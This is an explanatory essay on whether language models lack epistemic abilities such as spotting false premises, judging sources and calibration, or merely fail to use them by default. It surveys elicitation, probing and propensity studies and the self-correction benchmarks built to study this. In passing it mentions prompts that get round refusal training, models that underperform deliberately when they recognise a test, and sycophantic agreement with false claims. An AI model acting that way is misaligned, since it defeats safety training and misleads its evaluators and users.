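# Telling Missing Epistemic Abilities from Unexercised Ones in Language Models

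## Inability and default behaviour as two explanations of a failure

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. People use them to answer questions, evaluate documents and prepare decisions, so it matters whether a model can judge a source, notice a contradiction or estimate its own chance of being right. These are epistemic abilities, meaning abilities to form and state beliefs well. When a model fails at one of these tasks, it may lack the ability, or it may have the ability but not use it by default.

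When asked "How many eyes does the sun have?", one early model replied that the sun has one eye. The question rests on the false premise that the sun has eyes. The model may have been unable to detect this, or it may have been able to and answered anyway, because questions that start with "how many" nearly always call for a number.

Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Won't Get Fooled Again*, collected 2,365 false-premise questions, one of which illustrates both explanations. OpenAI's GPT-3 and MACAW, a smaller question-answering model, both answered yes when asked whether tigers' eggs are bigger than chickens' eggs. When asked whether tigers lay eggs at all, GPT-3 answered no, but MACAW again answered yes. So GPT-3 had the fact it needed and didn't use it, while MACAW showed no evidence of having it, at least on this item. ChatGPT could already handle such questions when Hu and colleagues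 wrote, but *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of a model that runs on users' own devices, found that the model made up answers to 69% of 110 false-premise questions.

An ability is missing if the model does not show it under any reasonable method of drawing it out, short of teaching it. It is unexercised if the model has it but does not use it under ordinary prompts. Researchers use "elicitation" for drawing out an ability, and "disposition" or "propensity" for what a model tends to do by default. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it tends to do. Philosophers have argued at length about what "can" means, but this rough contrast is enough for now.

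### Credulity, overconfidence and a missed contradiction

Credulity is accepting a claim or source without the scrutiny that the evidence calls for. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave models a workplace chat in which four sources disagree about a figure such as a company's customer retention rate. One source backs its number with a sample of 2,400 and a 95% confidence interval just 0.06 percentage points wide, which is impossible because a sample of that size gives an interval of about 3.5 points for a rate near 75%. A model that moves its estimate towards this source may lack the statistical ability to spot the error, or may have the ability but not use it while combining four opinions. Pradhan and Goley favour the second explanation, because the same models nearly always caught the impossible interval when they reviewed the claim on its own.

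Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, had leading models read values off charts and recorded their stated confidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol averaged 98 out of 100 in confidence and got 97% right. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also averaged 98 but got 84% right. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) attributes such overconfidence to a missing ability, arguing that models have learned from text how people express confidence, which is no guide to how often the model itself is right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) argues instead that overconfidence is a "readout failure", meaning that the model has a usable internal signal that its stated confidence does not reflect.

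The contradiction comes from *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human–LLM Dialogue* (Wang, Zhu and Ning, 2026). A user asks for help planning a trip with his wife and kids, and later asks for a wine-pairing dinner and a late-night jazz show. Models mostly go along with requests like this without mentioning the conflict. They may not have connected the children with the jazz show, or they may have made the connection but treated the latest instruction as the one to follow. Inability is a serious possibility here, because when asked directly whether a message conflicted with earlier ones, models did only slightly better on average, and GPT-5.5 did worse.

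### How a model turns a question into an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers (often many billions of them) that set how strongly the parts of its network act on one another. Developers set these weights in stages. In pre-training, the model reads an enormous body of text and repeatedly predicts the next token, and an algorithm nudges the weights to make the token that really came next more probable. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, write the quantity that training maximises as

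Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

which is the log-probability of each token uᵢ, given the k tokens before it and the weights Θ, added up over the text. Nothing in this formula rewards truth as such. Hu and colleagues also point out that questions with false premises are rare in ordinary writing, so a model gets little practice at continuing them with a correction.

Pre-training produces what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a base model. Post-training then makes that model usable. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specific dataset, such as examples of good replies, and reinforcement learning, in which developers reward outputs they want and penalise outputs they don't. Post-training can teach a model new things and can also change which of its existing habits it uses by default, and these two effects can look alike from the outside.

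After training, a user gives the model a prompt, the text it responds to. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, but its wording can change the answer a great deal. As the network processes the prompt, each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict some property from the activations, such as whether the question has a false premise. They can also steer the model by adding a vector to the activations, and see whether its behaviour changes.

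The final layer of the network gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities, and the model picks a token, often the most probable one. If we consider only the answers YES and NO, the probability of YES is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where the logit margin m is the logit of YES minus the logit of NO. The two answers are equally likely when m is zero, and NO is more likely when m is negative.

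A hypothetical case shows why margins are useful. A researcher gives a model six questions, three with a false premise and three without, and asks whether each contains an error. The margin is the model's score for YES minus its score for NO. The margins are −0.5, −1 and −2.5 for the flawed questions, and −2, −3 and −4 for the sound ones. All six are negative, so the model answers NO every time and misses all three false premises, even though the flawed questions mostly have higher margins than the sound ones.

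AUROC measures this as the chance that a score ranks a random positive case (here, a flawed question) above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. There are nine ways to pair a flawed question with a sound one, and the flawed question has the higher margin in eight of them, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. In this example the model separates the two kinds of question quite well. It fails because the typical margin is a little over 2 below the point where the answer flips, a distance called the threshold offset.

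AUROC depends only on ranking, so it doesn't measure how readily a model calls something false. *Beyond Belief* (2026), a study of susceptibility to misinformation, therefore reports it alongside a separate measure of that readiness, to distinguish real discrimination from indiscriminate scepticism. AUROC doesn't measure calibration either. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a model's stated forecasts and a probe of its activations both had an AUROC of about 0.76, but only the probe was well calibrated. Forecasts stated at 93% proved correct only 70% of the time.

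### Why a benchmark score cannot separate the two explanations

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, usually scored by accuracy, the percentage of correct answers. The model in the made-up case scores 50% because NO is right for the three sound questions. A model that could not tell which questions were flawed, and always answered NO, would also score 50%. *DistressBench* (2026), which tests how models respond to people in crisis, notes that "[o]mission and inability yield identical output".

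Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, state the difficulty mathematically. Test designers commonly model the chance of success on an item as

P = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, a sets how sharply success rises with ability, and σ is an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1. More ability always helps. Tendencies are different, since one can have too much or too little of them. A model that answers everything will bluff, and one that answers only when certain will be useless. So for tendencies Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use a product of two such curves,

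P = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

where θ is now the strength of the tendency and A is a scaling factor. Success is likely only when θ falls between b₁ and b₂. A low score can then come from too little ability or from a tendency outside the band, and the score by itself won't reveal which.

Accuracy also groups together outcomes that have little to do with either explanation. If the grader marks every non-answer as wrong, a model that invents facts gets the same score as one that abstains, declining to answer because the evidence does not settle the question. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) makes this criticism. *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026) reports that 49 of 450 outputs from Qwen models working on maths problems stopped before giving a final answer.

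The scoring rule can also cause a failure. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) gave models contradictory premises and accepted only "Indeterminate" as correct. But their prompt never told the models to use that label for contradictions, and in classical logic contradictory premises entail every conclusion, so there is a case for answering "True". Islam and colleagues concede that a response may reflect how the model read the labels as well as whether it noticed the contradiction.

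Better test design removes some of the ambiguity. A model that doubted every question would do very well on a test in which every question has a false premise. Researchers guard against this with a matched control, a near-identical item on which the opposite response is correct. Hu and colleagues' annotators changed a request for software developed by Edison into a request for software developed by Bill Gates. With such controls, researchers can detect blanket doubt or blanket compliance, but they still can't tell whether a model that fails could have done better.

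### What depends on the diagnosis

If a model has an ability but doesn't exercise it by default, some other wording of the prompt should bring it out, so failure under one prompt is weak evidence that the model will fail under another. If the model lacks the ability, rewording should make no lasting difference. Current models' behaviour does vary with the form of the request. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy), found that most of the models it tested objected to a false statement less often when it appeared in a request for reading material than when the user asked whether it was true.

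The two explanations also lead to different predictions about larger models. A missing ability may well appear as models become more capable, but a more capable model can still have the same disposition. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) measured how often models commit to a prediction on matters nobody could know, and found rates from 0 to 100% that did not follow capability.

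The two explanations also differ in how hard the failure is to fix. An instruction, or a few hundred fine-tuning examples, might be enough to change a default. The same examples are unlikely to supply a missing ability, and they might teach a superficial imitation of it, such as doubting every question. Unexercised abilities are not always easy to bring out, however. When Pradhan and Goley told models exactly which statistical checks to run, the models that came to trust the impossible figures less also came to trust valid ones less.

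A model might also underperform deliberately, since some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. The concern here, however, is with ordinary defaults.

### Four kinds of test

Researchers have four main ways to investigate whether a low score reflects inability or default behaviour. The simplest is to change the prompt and see whether the model shows the ability under different instructions. For the sun question, they could first ask whether the sun has eyes. This works on any model, including those whose weights are secret, though a prompt that points to the error may give away part of the answer.

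Researchers can also use the output probabilities to check whether the model's scores separate flawed questions from sound ones even when its final answers do not, as with the six margins.

A probe tests whether a model's activations contain the relevant information, and steering tests whether changing the activations changes the answer. Both tests matter because, as van Duijn and colleagues warn, a powerful probe may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer off the model, and a model may contain information it never uses.

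Finally, researchers can fine-tune the model on a small dataset and check whether the ability appears after fewer examples than it would take to teach it from scratch, though that baseline is hard to estimate.

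## What it means to say that a model can do something

A model lacks an ability if no reasonable method can draw it out, but this doesn't settle what counts as having an ability. The standard shouldn't be so lax that a model has every ability a contrived prompt can make it appear to have, or so strict that failing one badly worded question proves an ability missing. Linguists and philosophers faced much the same problem with people long before language models existed.

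### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what speakers know of their language, from performance, what they do with it on a particular occasion. A tired speaker can garble a sentence without having forgotten any grammar. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, restate the distinction so that it doesn't presuppose human-like knowledge. They define performance as how well a system's behaviour meets some standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Good performance doesn't guarantee competence, since a student can do well on a test by cheating.

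Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers apply the distinction to models in only one direction. Researchers ask whether a model that does well has memorised the answers, but they tend to conclude that a model that does badly can't do the task. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that this comes from a reasonable wish to avoid anthropomorphism. van Duijn and colleagues use the primatologist Frans de Waal's term "anthropodenial" for the opposite error, dismissing a capacity because it doesn't look human. The claim that researchers are one-sided rests on examples rather than a survey of the literature, and research on elicitation is a clear exception.

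The mistake they have in mind is overlooking auxiliary factors, which are causes of failure outside the competence under test. One kind is an extra demand in the task. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested whether models know that "every child has studied" is better English than "every child have studied". They asked some models outright which sentence was better, and they also compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. The models often did better when judged by these probabilities. Answering a question about grammar is a different skill from tracking grammar, so failing the question is only weak evidence that a model can't track the grammar.

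A model may also have too little computation available before it must answer. The same model can fail a problem when it must answer immediately but solve it when it can write out its reasoning first. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that refines its internal state a variable number of times before answering. It had to fill in the blank in a sentence about someone who needed larger jars because the ___ were too big. With few rounds of refinement it preferred "jars", and with more it preferred the correct answer, "glow sticks".

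Finally, one process inside a network can interfere with another. Small networks trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) can develop a general method and still give wrong answers, because memorised answers interfere with it until later training removes them. Similar interference could be one cause of credulity. A model might internally represent a claim as impossible but still accept it in its reply, because its habit of going along with the user is stronger.

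Researchers often disagree about whether a demand is auxiliary. Models did well on letter puzzles such as completing a pattern in the alphabet, but worse when Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. The scores are consistent with both this explanation and that of Webb and colleagues, who replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in a list, which the models did badly and which isn't analogy.

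A researcher could excuse any failure by supposing some unnamed auxiliary factor. The excuse carries weight only if the researcher can name the factor and show that performance recovers without it. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a critique of arguments against attributing mental states to language models, holds that an isolated failure is rarely enough to rule out a capacity that the rest of the evidence supports. This reasoning does not apply to a model that has never succeeded at any task requiring the capacity.

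### The conditional analysis

"Under ideal conditions" doesn't specify which conditions count. To be able to do X, a model must do X reliably over a range of test items. Doing X once isn't enough, because a program that picks every token at random would eventually type out a proof without being able to prove theorems. But requiring reliability under all conditions would be too strict, since an antiques expert who can spot a forged vase still has that ability in the dark.

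Much practical work on models seems to assume that a model can do X if it reliably does X under some set of conditions. These conditions include the wording of the prompt, the method for picking tokens and how much reasoning the model is allowed. This definition explains why researchers try many prompts before they conclude that a model lacks an ability.

This definition is too generous, however. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model outputs 57, which is correct, but it hasn't added anything. A tester could put the right answer into the prompt for every sum, and the model would be right every time. Under the definition, it would count as able to add, because conditions exist in which it reliably gives correct sums. Less artificial cases are common. A model may have seen the test and its answers during training. BERT, an early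 language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely through shortcuts such as labeling any conclusion as following if it shared enough words with the premises.

The conditional analysis of model abilities adds a clause to exclude such cases. A model can do X if and only if there are some conditions in which the following holds reliably across test items:

*If the best explanation of the model's output is that it is directed at doing X, then the model succeeds at X.*

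"Directed at doing X" means roughly what "trying to do X" means for people, but it doesn't require the model to have intentions. We can test whether a model's behaviour is directed at doing X by changing its input. The output should change when the difference matters to X and stay the same when it doesn't.

The model that was told to output 57 fails the test of sensitivity, because it still outputs 57 if the question becomes 24 + 34. Now suppose the user had asked for a random number between 50 and 60, and the model happened to output 57. This model fails the test of insensitivity, because its answer may well change if the user writes "plus" instead of the plus sign. Neither output is directed at addition, so neither is evidence that the model can add. But a model's output can be directed at addition and still be wrong. A model that doesn't carry might give 51 for 27 + 34, 52 for 28 + 34,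 and 51 again for "27 plus 34". These errors do count against its ability to add.

Real models often only partly pass the test. McCoy and colleagues report that GPT-4, now an old model, decoded a simple cipher 51% of the time when the hidden sentence was likely English, but only 13% of the time when it was unlikely, even though the cipher works the same way in both cases. Models that reason at length before answering do much better, but the effect hasn't disappeared entirely.

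The conditional analysis ignores outputs that aren't directed at the task, and for credulity and overconfidence this is its most important consequence. If a user asks for a summary of a weak study and the model summarises it without comment, the best explanation is that the output was directed at summarising the study and not at judging its evidence, so the model hasn't failed at judging evidence. An ability is unexercised, more exactly, when the model succeeds if its output is directed at the task, but under ordinary prompts its output is directed at something else. Post-training often changes what models attempt without removing their abilities. For example, a chat model trained to refuse to write hate speech can usually still write it when someone finds a prompt that gets round the refusal.

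However, this analysis can make it too easy for a model to count as having an ability. If a model attempts X on only a few easy items, its success on them is little evidence of how it would do on the rest. In an extreme case, training might be so thorough that no prompt could get the model to attempt X. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would say that it had lost the ability. The ability also counts as missing under the definition of a missing ability as one that no reasonable elicitation can bring out.

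Behaviour also can't show which of two methods a model uses if both always give the same outputs. Millière and Rathkopf would say this often doesn't matter. They use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for denying that a model is competent just because its method differs from the human one. A general procedure for addition counts as competence even if no human uses it, whereas a table of memorised sums doesn't, because it lacks the answers to new sums.

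### Applying the test to a dubious source

In this invented example, three models each read a web page that recommends a herbal extract for migraine. The page relies on a trial with 12 patients and no comparison group, run by the company that sells the extract. A researcher asks each model to rate from 0 to 10 how well the page supports its claim, and all three answer 3. The researcher then makes two new versions of the page. In one, the trial is large, randomised and independent. In the other, the trial is just as weak as before, but the prose is better and the layout more professional. The models' ratings are shown below.

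| Version of the page | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Strong trial, same presentation | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| Weak trial, better presentation | 3 | 3 | 8 |

Model A's ratings follow the evidence. Model B gives everything a low rating. Its 3 for the original page was therefore right by coincidence, much like the 57. Model C rates presentation.

The test is harder to apply here than in arithmetic. Ratings vary somewhat between runs, so the researcher has to repeat each question and measure the size of the shift. It is also less clear which changes are irrelevant. Replacing a plus sign with "plus" doesn't change a sum, but a careless layout may be weak evidence of a careless author, so a reader who ignored it completely might be making a mistake. To decide which changes should affect a model's ratings, the researcher needs a standard for good evidence, and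 the ratings might reflect a different but reasonable one.

Passing the behavioural test shows only what the model is attempting, not how well it does it. Model A might rate the strong trial at 8 when specialists would rate it at 5. It would then be judging sources badly, and whether that counts as a missing ability would depend on whether its ratings improved under other conditions.

### When the request to check supplies part of the ability

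In the migraine example, the researcher asked each model to assess the page. Such a request is harmless in arithmetic, where "what is 23 + 34?" simply presents the sum. But "check this for errors" also gives the model a hint that the document may contain errors and an instruction to look for them. Critical readers do not usually get this help. We admire them partly because they notice for themselves when something needs checking, as a good doctor thinks to order a test that any medical student could interpret.

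The conditional analysis leaves out cases in which the model's output isn't directed at checking, which are the cases in which the model failed to notice that a check was due. To study that failure, a researcher has to treat noticing as a separate ability. The test items would be ordinary requests, such as summaries or travel plans, some with a flaw in the material and some without. The model would succeed by pointing out the flaw if there is one and otherwise just doing the task. In such a test, the wording of the prompt can't be treated as a neutral background condition.

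An epistemic ability can be divided into three components: carrying out a check when told to, recognising that a check is needed, and acting on the result. *Mis-prompt* (2025), a benchmark for errors that models must handle without being told about them, similarly scores detection, identification, correction and guidance as four separate tasks.

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a small case study, describes a model that didn't at first mention all the errors it was able to find. The researchers gave it chemistry results with five planted errors, including a yield above 100% and a confusion of litres with millilitres. The model pointed out three in its first reply. A follow-up was enough for it to find the other two, before anyone had asked it to audit the results line by line, and the explicit audit found nothing new. With five errors and one fixed order of questions, the study can't establish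 how much an instruction to audit would have helped at the start. The follow-up may also have made the model less certain about correct results, since the researchers coded its verdict on an error-free case as "accepted" at first but "indeterminate" at the second turn.

In other cases, models seem to be weak at the check itself. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two somewhat dated models, Pixtral-Large and Qwen2.5-VL, as reviewers of scientific manuscripts containing 145 verified errors. On average, they caught 12.1% of the errors when simply asked for a review and 22.2% when directed to verify the content. Not recognising the need to check therefore accounts for some of the failure, but the models still missed nearly four in five errors when told to look for them. Detection also varied widely by type of error. Under the ordinary prompt, Pixtral-Large caught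 about 70% of invalid statistical claims and p-value errors, while neither model caught any case where the text had reversed the direction of a trend.

A model can recognize an error and still fail to correct it. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) asked five models to reconsider their answers. On a set of questions with objective answers, the models were roughly 3 to 21 times as likely to revise a wrong answer as a right one, so they had some signal of their own errors. Yet their overall accuracy hardly changed. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. It revises 10 of its 20 wrong answers and corrects 4 of those. It also revises 4 of its 80 right answers and gets all 4 wrong. The model was ten times as likely to revise a wrong answer as a right one, but its score is still 80. In the chemistry study, the model noticed the confusion of units but then got the corrected calculation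 wrong.

### Whether this undermines the distinction

Someone could object that the distinction between missing and unexercised abilities no longer holds if noticing when to check is part of an epistemic ability. A model that checks only when told to would then lack part of the ability. Any prompt that brought out good behaviour would be supplying the missing part, so no epistemic ability would count as merely unexercised.

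What a model's failure shows depends partly on which ability is in question. Millière and Rathkopf call a demand auxiliary if it is conceptually independent of the competence under test. Having to notice that a source needs evaluating is independent of the ability to evaluate sources on request, but not of the ability to read critically. So if a model summarizes a weak study without mentioning its weaknesses, the omission can count against the claim that the model reads critically without counting against the claim that it can evaluate sources. These conclusions are consistent as long as researchers state which claim they are testing.

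Elicitation can also test whether recognition itself is missing or unexercised, as long as it doesn't point at the flaw. One safeguard is to give the model the same instruction with every item, for instance to mention anything that would change how much a careful reader relied on the material, so that the instruction carries no information about which items are flawed. If the model then raises concerns about the flawed items but not their matched controls, it had the ability to recognise when a check was due and wasn't using it. If it raises concerns about everything, the instruction has only made it more suspicious.

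Even an instruction that is the same for every item can reveal what kind of flaw to look for. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) had a model look for errors in written chains of reasoning under different instructions. Asked only whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, the model caught 31% of omissions (missing necessary premises). A prompt built on a taxonomy of errors raised this by 48 percentage points without increasing false alarms on sound reasoning. A prompt aimed at omissions added another 11 points, but false alarms rose from 20% to 50% and the model became worse at finding contradictions and made-up facts.

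The taxonomy seems to have elicited an ability the model already had. The model could tell reasoning with an omission from sound reasoning, but it may not have counted a missing premise as an "error". The targeted prompt seems mostly to have made the model more suspicious. Both results depended on an operator who already knew that omissions were a problem, but *Critical or Compliant?* concludes that the errors most in need of detection are the ones nobody has thought to name.

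For a narrow task such as reviewing statistics, a model's ability to recognize when to check something may matter little in practice, because a developer can give it a standing instruction to check everything. This is less likely to work for a general assistant, because there is no clear limit to what one could check in a document, and each extra check risks a false alarm. The assistant therefore needs skill in choosing what to check, which a standing instruction can't replace.

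The distinction between missing and unexercised abilities therefore still applies, but to each component separately. A credulous model may have an unexercised ability to evaluate sources but lack the ability to recognise when to do so. Recognition depends on both how readily the model starts checking and how well it picks out the cases that need a check. Starting too readily or not readily enough does harm, but picking out the right cases more accurately is always better. Work on measuring propensities uses different mathematics for these two kinds of quantity.

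### Measuring abilities and propensities

The curve that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use for propensities is shaped like a hill, with the ideal band between b₁ and b₂ at the top. As a plain product of two logistic curves it has a flaw, which is that the peak gets lower as the band gets narrower. This would mean that even a model with exactly the right propensity must often fail an item that demands precision. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues correct for it with

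P = σ(a′(θ − b₁)) · σ(a′(b₂ − θ)) / σ(a′r)²

where r is half the width of the band and a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1 is a slope that steepens for narrow bands. The chance of success is now exactly 1 in the middle of the band and close to one half at its edges. If the upper limit moves off to infinity, the falling curve disappears and the ordinary ability curve is left. An ability is thus the special case of a propensity of which one can't have too much.

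One of the four propensities they measured is ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to give opinions on subjects one does not know. The scale runs from −3, extreme reticence, to +3, extreme readiness to give such opinions. In one item, a journalist asks an economics analyst how an experimental biomedical technology, a subject far outside the analyst's field, will affect world markets. The analyst can give a confident analysis, admit the lack of expertise and refer the journalist to specialists, or talk about inflation instead. The item's band runs from −3 to +2, since even a very reticent model would pick the referral. If a equals 1, the formula gives a model at 0 a 99% chance of choosing correctly, a model at +2 about 52%, and a model at +3 about 19%.

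A band of propensity levels holds information that a single ideal level would lose. Some items are unaffected by the propensity, so any level works. Others require exact neutrality. The midpoint is zero for both, but the band is unlimited for the first kind and has no width for the second.

To place models on the scale, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote rubrics describing each level and had GPT-4.1 use them to assign a band to each of about 1,400 multiple-choice items. They kept the items easy so that lack of ability would rarely explain a wrong choice. They gave the items to twelve models, once without special instructions and then under seven system prompts, which are instructions placed before the user's question. The prompts asked for preferences ranging from one extreme to the other. A model's propensity is the value of θ that makes its pattern of right and wrong choices most probable.

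Without instructions, the models were fairly moderate on ultracrepidarianism, scoring between −0.71 and +0.64. When they were instructed to show a particular level, the correlation between the level requested and the level measured was 0.89 or more for eleven of the twelve models. The correlation was lower for OpenAI's o1 because of a single failed estimate. A prompt can therefore largely change how ready a model is to pronounce on matters beyond its knowledge, at least in multiple-choice questions that practically describe the trap. This doesn't show that a model told to be modest will be modest about the right things. Llama 3.2, a small model, stayed on the cautious side even when told to be as forward as possible. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues can't say whether it resisted the instruction or was unable to follow it, which shows how hard it is to keep ability out of the measurement.

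They then tested whether propensities help to predict failure. They gave 360 questions with accompanying passages, half of them unanswerable from the passage, to models steered towards reticence, neutrality or overreach. For each model, they trained a classifier to predict which questions it would get right. Classifiers that used only the questions' demands on 18 abilities had an average AUROC of roughly 0.67 to 0.69, depending on how the models had been steered. Adding each question's band for ultracrepidarianism raised this by just under 0.02. On six existing benchmarks not designed with propensities in mind, adding the bands for three propensities raised AUROC by 0.019 when the classifier predicted results on a benchmark it hadn't seen, with gains for 10 of 12 models. The bands added almost nothing when the classifier had trained on other questions from the same benchmarks.

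These gains are small, and they come from describing the questions better. The classifiers received the questions' bands but not the models' measured propensities, so the experiment doesn't directly show that a model's tendency to overreach predicts where it will fail. It does support the weaker claim that the abilities a question requires don't fully explain why models get it wrong.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, released in October 2026 by a team that includes several of the same researchers, extends the approach to 28 propensities and 8,376 generated items. Most of the propensities come from the psychology of motives, personality and values. Ultracrepidarianism, with 252 items, bears most directly on forming and stating beliefs. The battery has no rubric for credulity or for readiness to check. Each item's band extends to one end of the scale, so an item can detect either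 too much of a tendency or too little, but not both.

To check quality, a second model assigned bands to the finished items without seeing the intended ones. It matched the intended band exactly for 30.5% of items and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%. Since both models worked from the same rubrics, this agreement measures consistency and can't show that the bands are correct. The team has not yet used the battery to estimate any model's propensities.

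## Evidence from changing the prompt

A prompt doesn't change a model's weights. So if a model misses false premises under one wording and reliably catches them under another, it must already have had the ability, unless the new wording did part of the checking for it.

Researchers therefore look for prompt changes that reveal as little as possible. They can ask about the relevant fact separately, move the same error to another place in the conversation, or tell the model in general terms to be careful.

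### Asking the embedded question directly

*Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) studies direct and loaded political questions. A loaded question contains an assumption, sometimes in a single word. In the paper's example, "Has Anna skipped school again?", the word "again" implies that she has skipped school before. A direct question asks the model about the assumption separately.

Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Whispers that Shake Foundations*, tested models on facts from the database Wikidata. They first asked a model a plain question about each fact, such as when Einstein won the Nobel Prize in Physics, and kept only the facts it got right. Then they inserted a false detail into a question template, for example by asking why Einstein received the 1920 prize (he received the 1921 prize). Llama-2-13b, now long out of date, answered all 4,004 direct questions correctly but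 only 24.3% of the matching false-premise questions.

The model scored 100% because Yuan and colleagues had removed every fact it got wrong. In their smaller set of questions about prizes, this filter removed about half of the candidate facts for the same model. They found that a model that could state a fact usually failed to use it when a question contradicted it. A correct answer to the direct question is good evidence that the model had the fact, but weaker evidence that it could detect a false premise. Detecting one also requires two things that the direct question doesn't test: noticing that the year in the question differs from the year the model would give, and treating the difference as worth mentioning.

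Newer models do better, but a user's phrasing still affects whether they challenge a false claim. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) took about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, most of them clearly true or clearly false. They turned each claim into five requests, starting with a neutral question and taking the claim more and more for granted, up to a demand for an article supporting it with citations. They tested models available in December 2025, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, they failed to challenge 26 to 42% of the false claims on average. For the most demanding requests, this rose to between 37 and 70%.

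A model has the same facts in its weights for all five requests, so some of these failures must come from how it responds to the request. But stronger wording raised agreement with true claims as well as false ones, so the loaded requests seem to have made the models more agreeable in general. A model that writes a one-sided article when asked may also be following the instruction without having missed anything.

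Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 responses in which two of the models had supported false claims. The written reasoning expressed some uncertainty in 57% of them, which suggests that the model had doubts it didn't act on. But in most of those cases, the model also made small factual errors while assembling evidence for the claim, and based its conclusion on them. It's hard to tell whether such a response shows a missing ability or an unexercised one, since the model expressed doubt but may have lacked the knowledge to resolve it.

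Direct questions got models to catch the impossible statistic in Pradhan and Goley's study, but barely helped them catch conflicts between a user's own messages in Wang, Zhu and Ning's. One difference is that a reviewer can find the impossible interval within a single claim, while the conflict between young children and a late-night jazz show depends on an unstated inference.

The form of a direct question can also make a model look more able than it is. A question that offers two options reveals that one of them is right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six frontier models could judge a writer's age, using forced-choice and open-ended questions on the same material. It found that the forced-choice format overstated the models' ability.

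### Moving the error

A second design keeps the mistake the same but changes who appears to have made it. Chat models receive a conversation as one text, with markers showing which parts come from the user and which from the model. A researcher can therefore write a false statement into the model's part and let the model continue from there.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, used this to ask whether models that don't correct themselves are unable to. In the simplest case, the user asks for 1 + 1 and the text continues with "The answer is 3." In one version this sentence stands in the model's reply, and in the other it stands in the user's message. If the model corrects the user's error but lets its own pass, it can't be for lack of arithmetic. Tsui defines the blind spot as

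1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

where accuracy is the share of items on which the model still reaches the right final answer. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, recovered from 99.7% of simple errors when they were the user's and 42.7% when they were its own, a blind spot of about 57%. Over 14 open models without reasoning training, the average was 64.5%.

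Tsui then added the word "Wait" after the model's error and let the model continue. This reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The table gives the average accuracy of the models without reasoning training on the three parts of the benchmark.

| Type of error | Model's own | User's | Model's own, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple slips, such as 1 + 1 = 3 | 50% | 91% | 96% |
| Errors planted in school maths solutions | 18% | 88% | 80% |
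| Genuine errors from other model-written solutions | 20% | 62% | 50% |

"Wait" has no mathematical content, yet it restored most of the missing accuracy, which is about as clear a case of an unexercised ability as prompting can provide. But the word isn't entirely neutral. In ordinary writing it often comes just before a correction, so it suggests that there is an error, and in this benchmark there always is one. About half of the simple slips also concern which of two numbers is larger or smaller, so the model can correct them just by changing its answer. The maths solutions are better evidence because the model has to work out the correct result.

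It is unclear how much this tells us about the mistakes models make on their own, since hardly any model would say that 1 + 1 is 3 unless someone wrote the error into its response. When Tsui took errors that three small models had made themselves and presented them as coming from the user, the models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. Some of the rest may still reflect unexercised ability, since models also tend to go along with users. But a model's natural errors are concentrated where its knowledge is weak, so inability could well explain most of them. The 64.5% therefore measures how often models fail to use an ability they have, not what share of their own errors they could have caught.

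*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) gives a further reason to expect this. It distinguishes detecting, locating and correcting an error, and reports that the weaker models it tested corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one. It proposes that stronger models no longer make shallow errors, and that the deeper errors they still make are harder to correct.

### Why the position of an error matters

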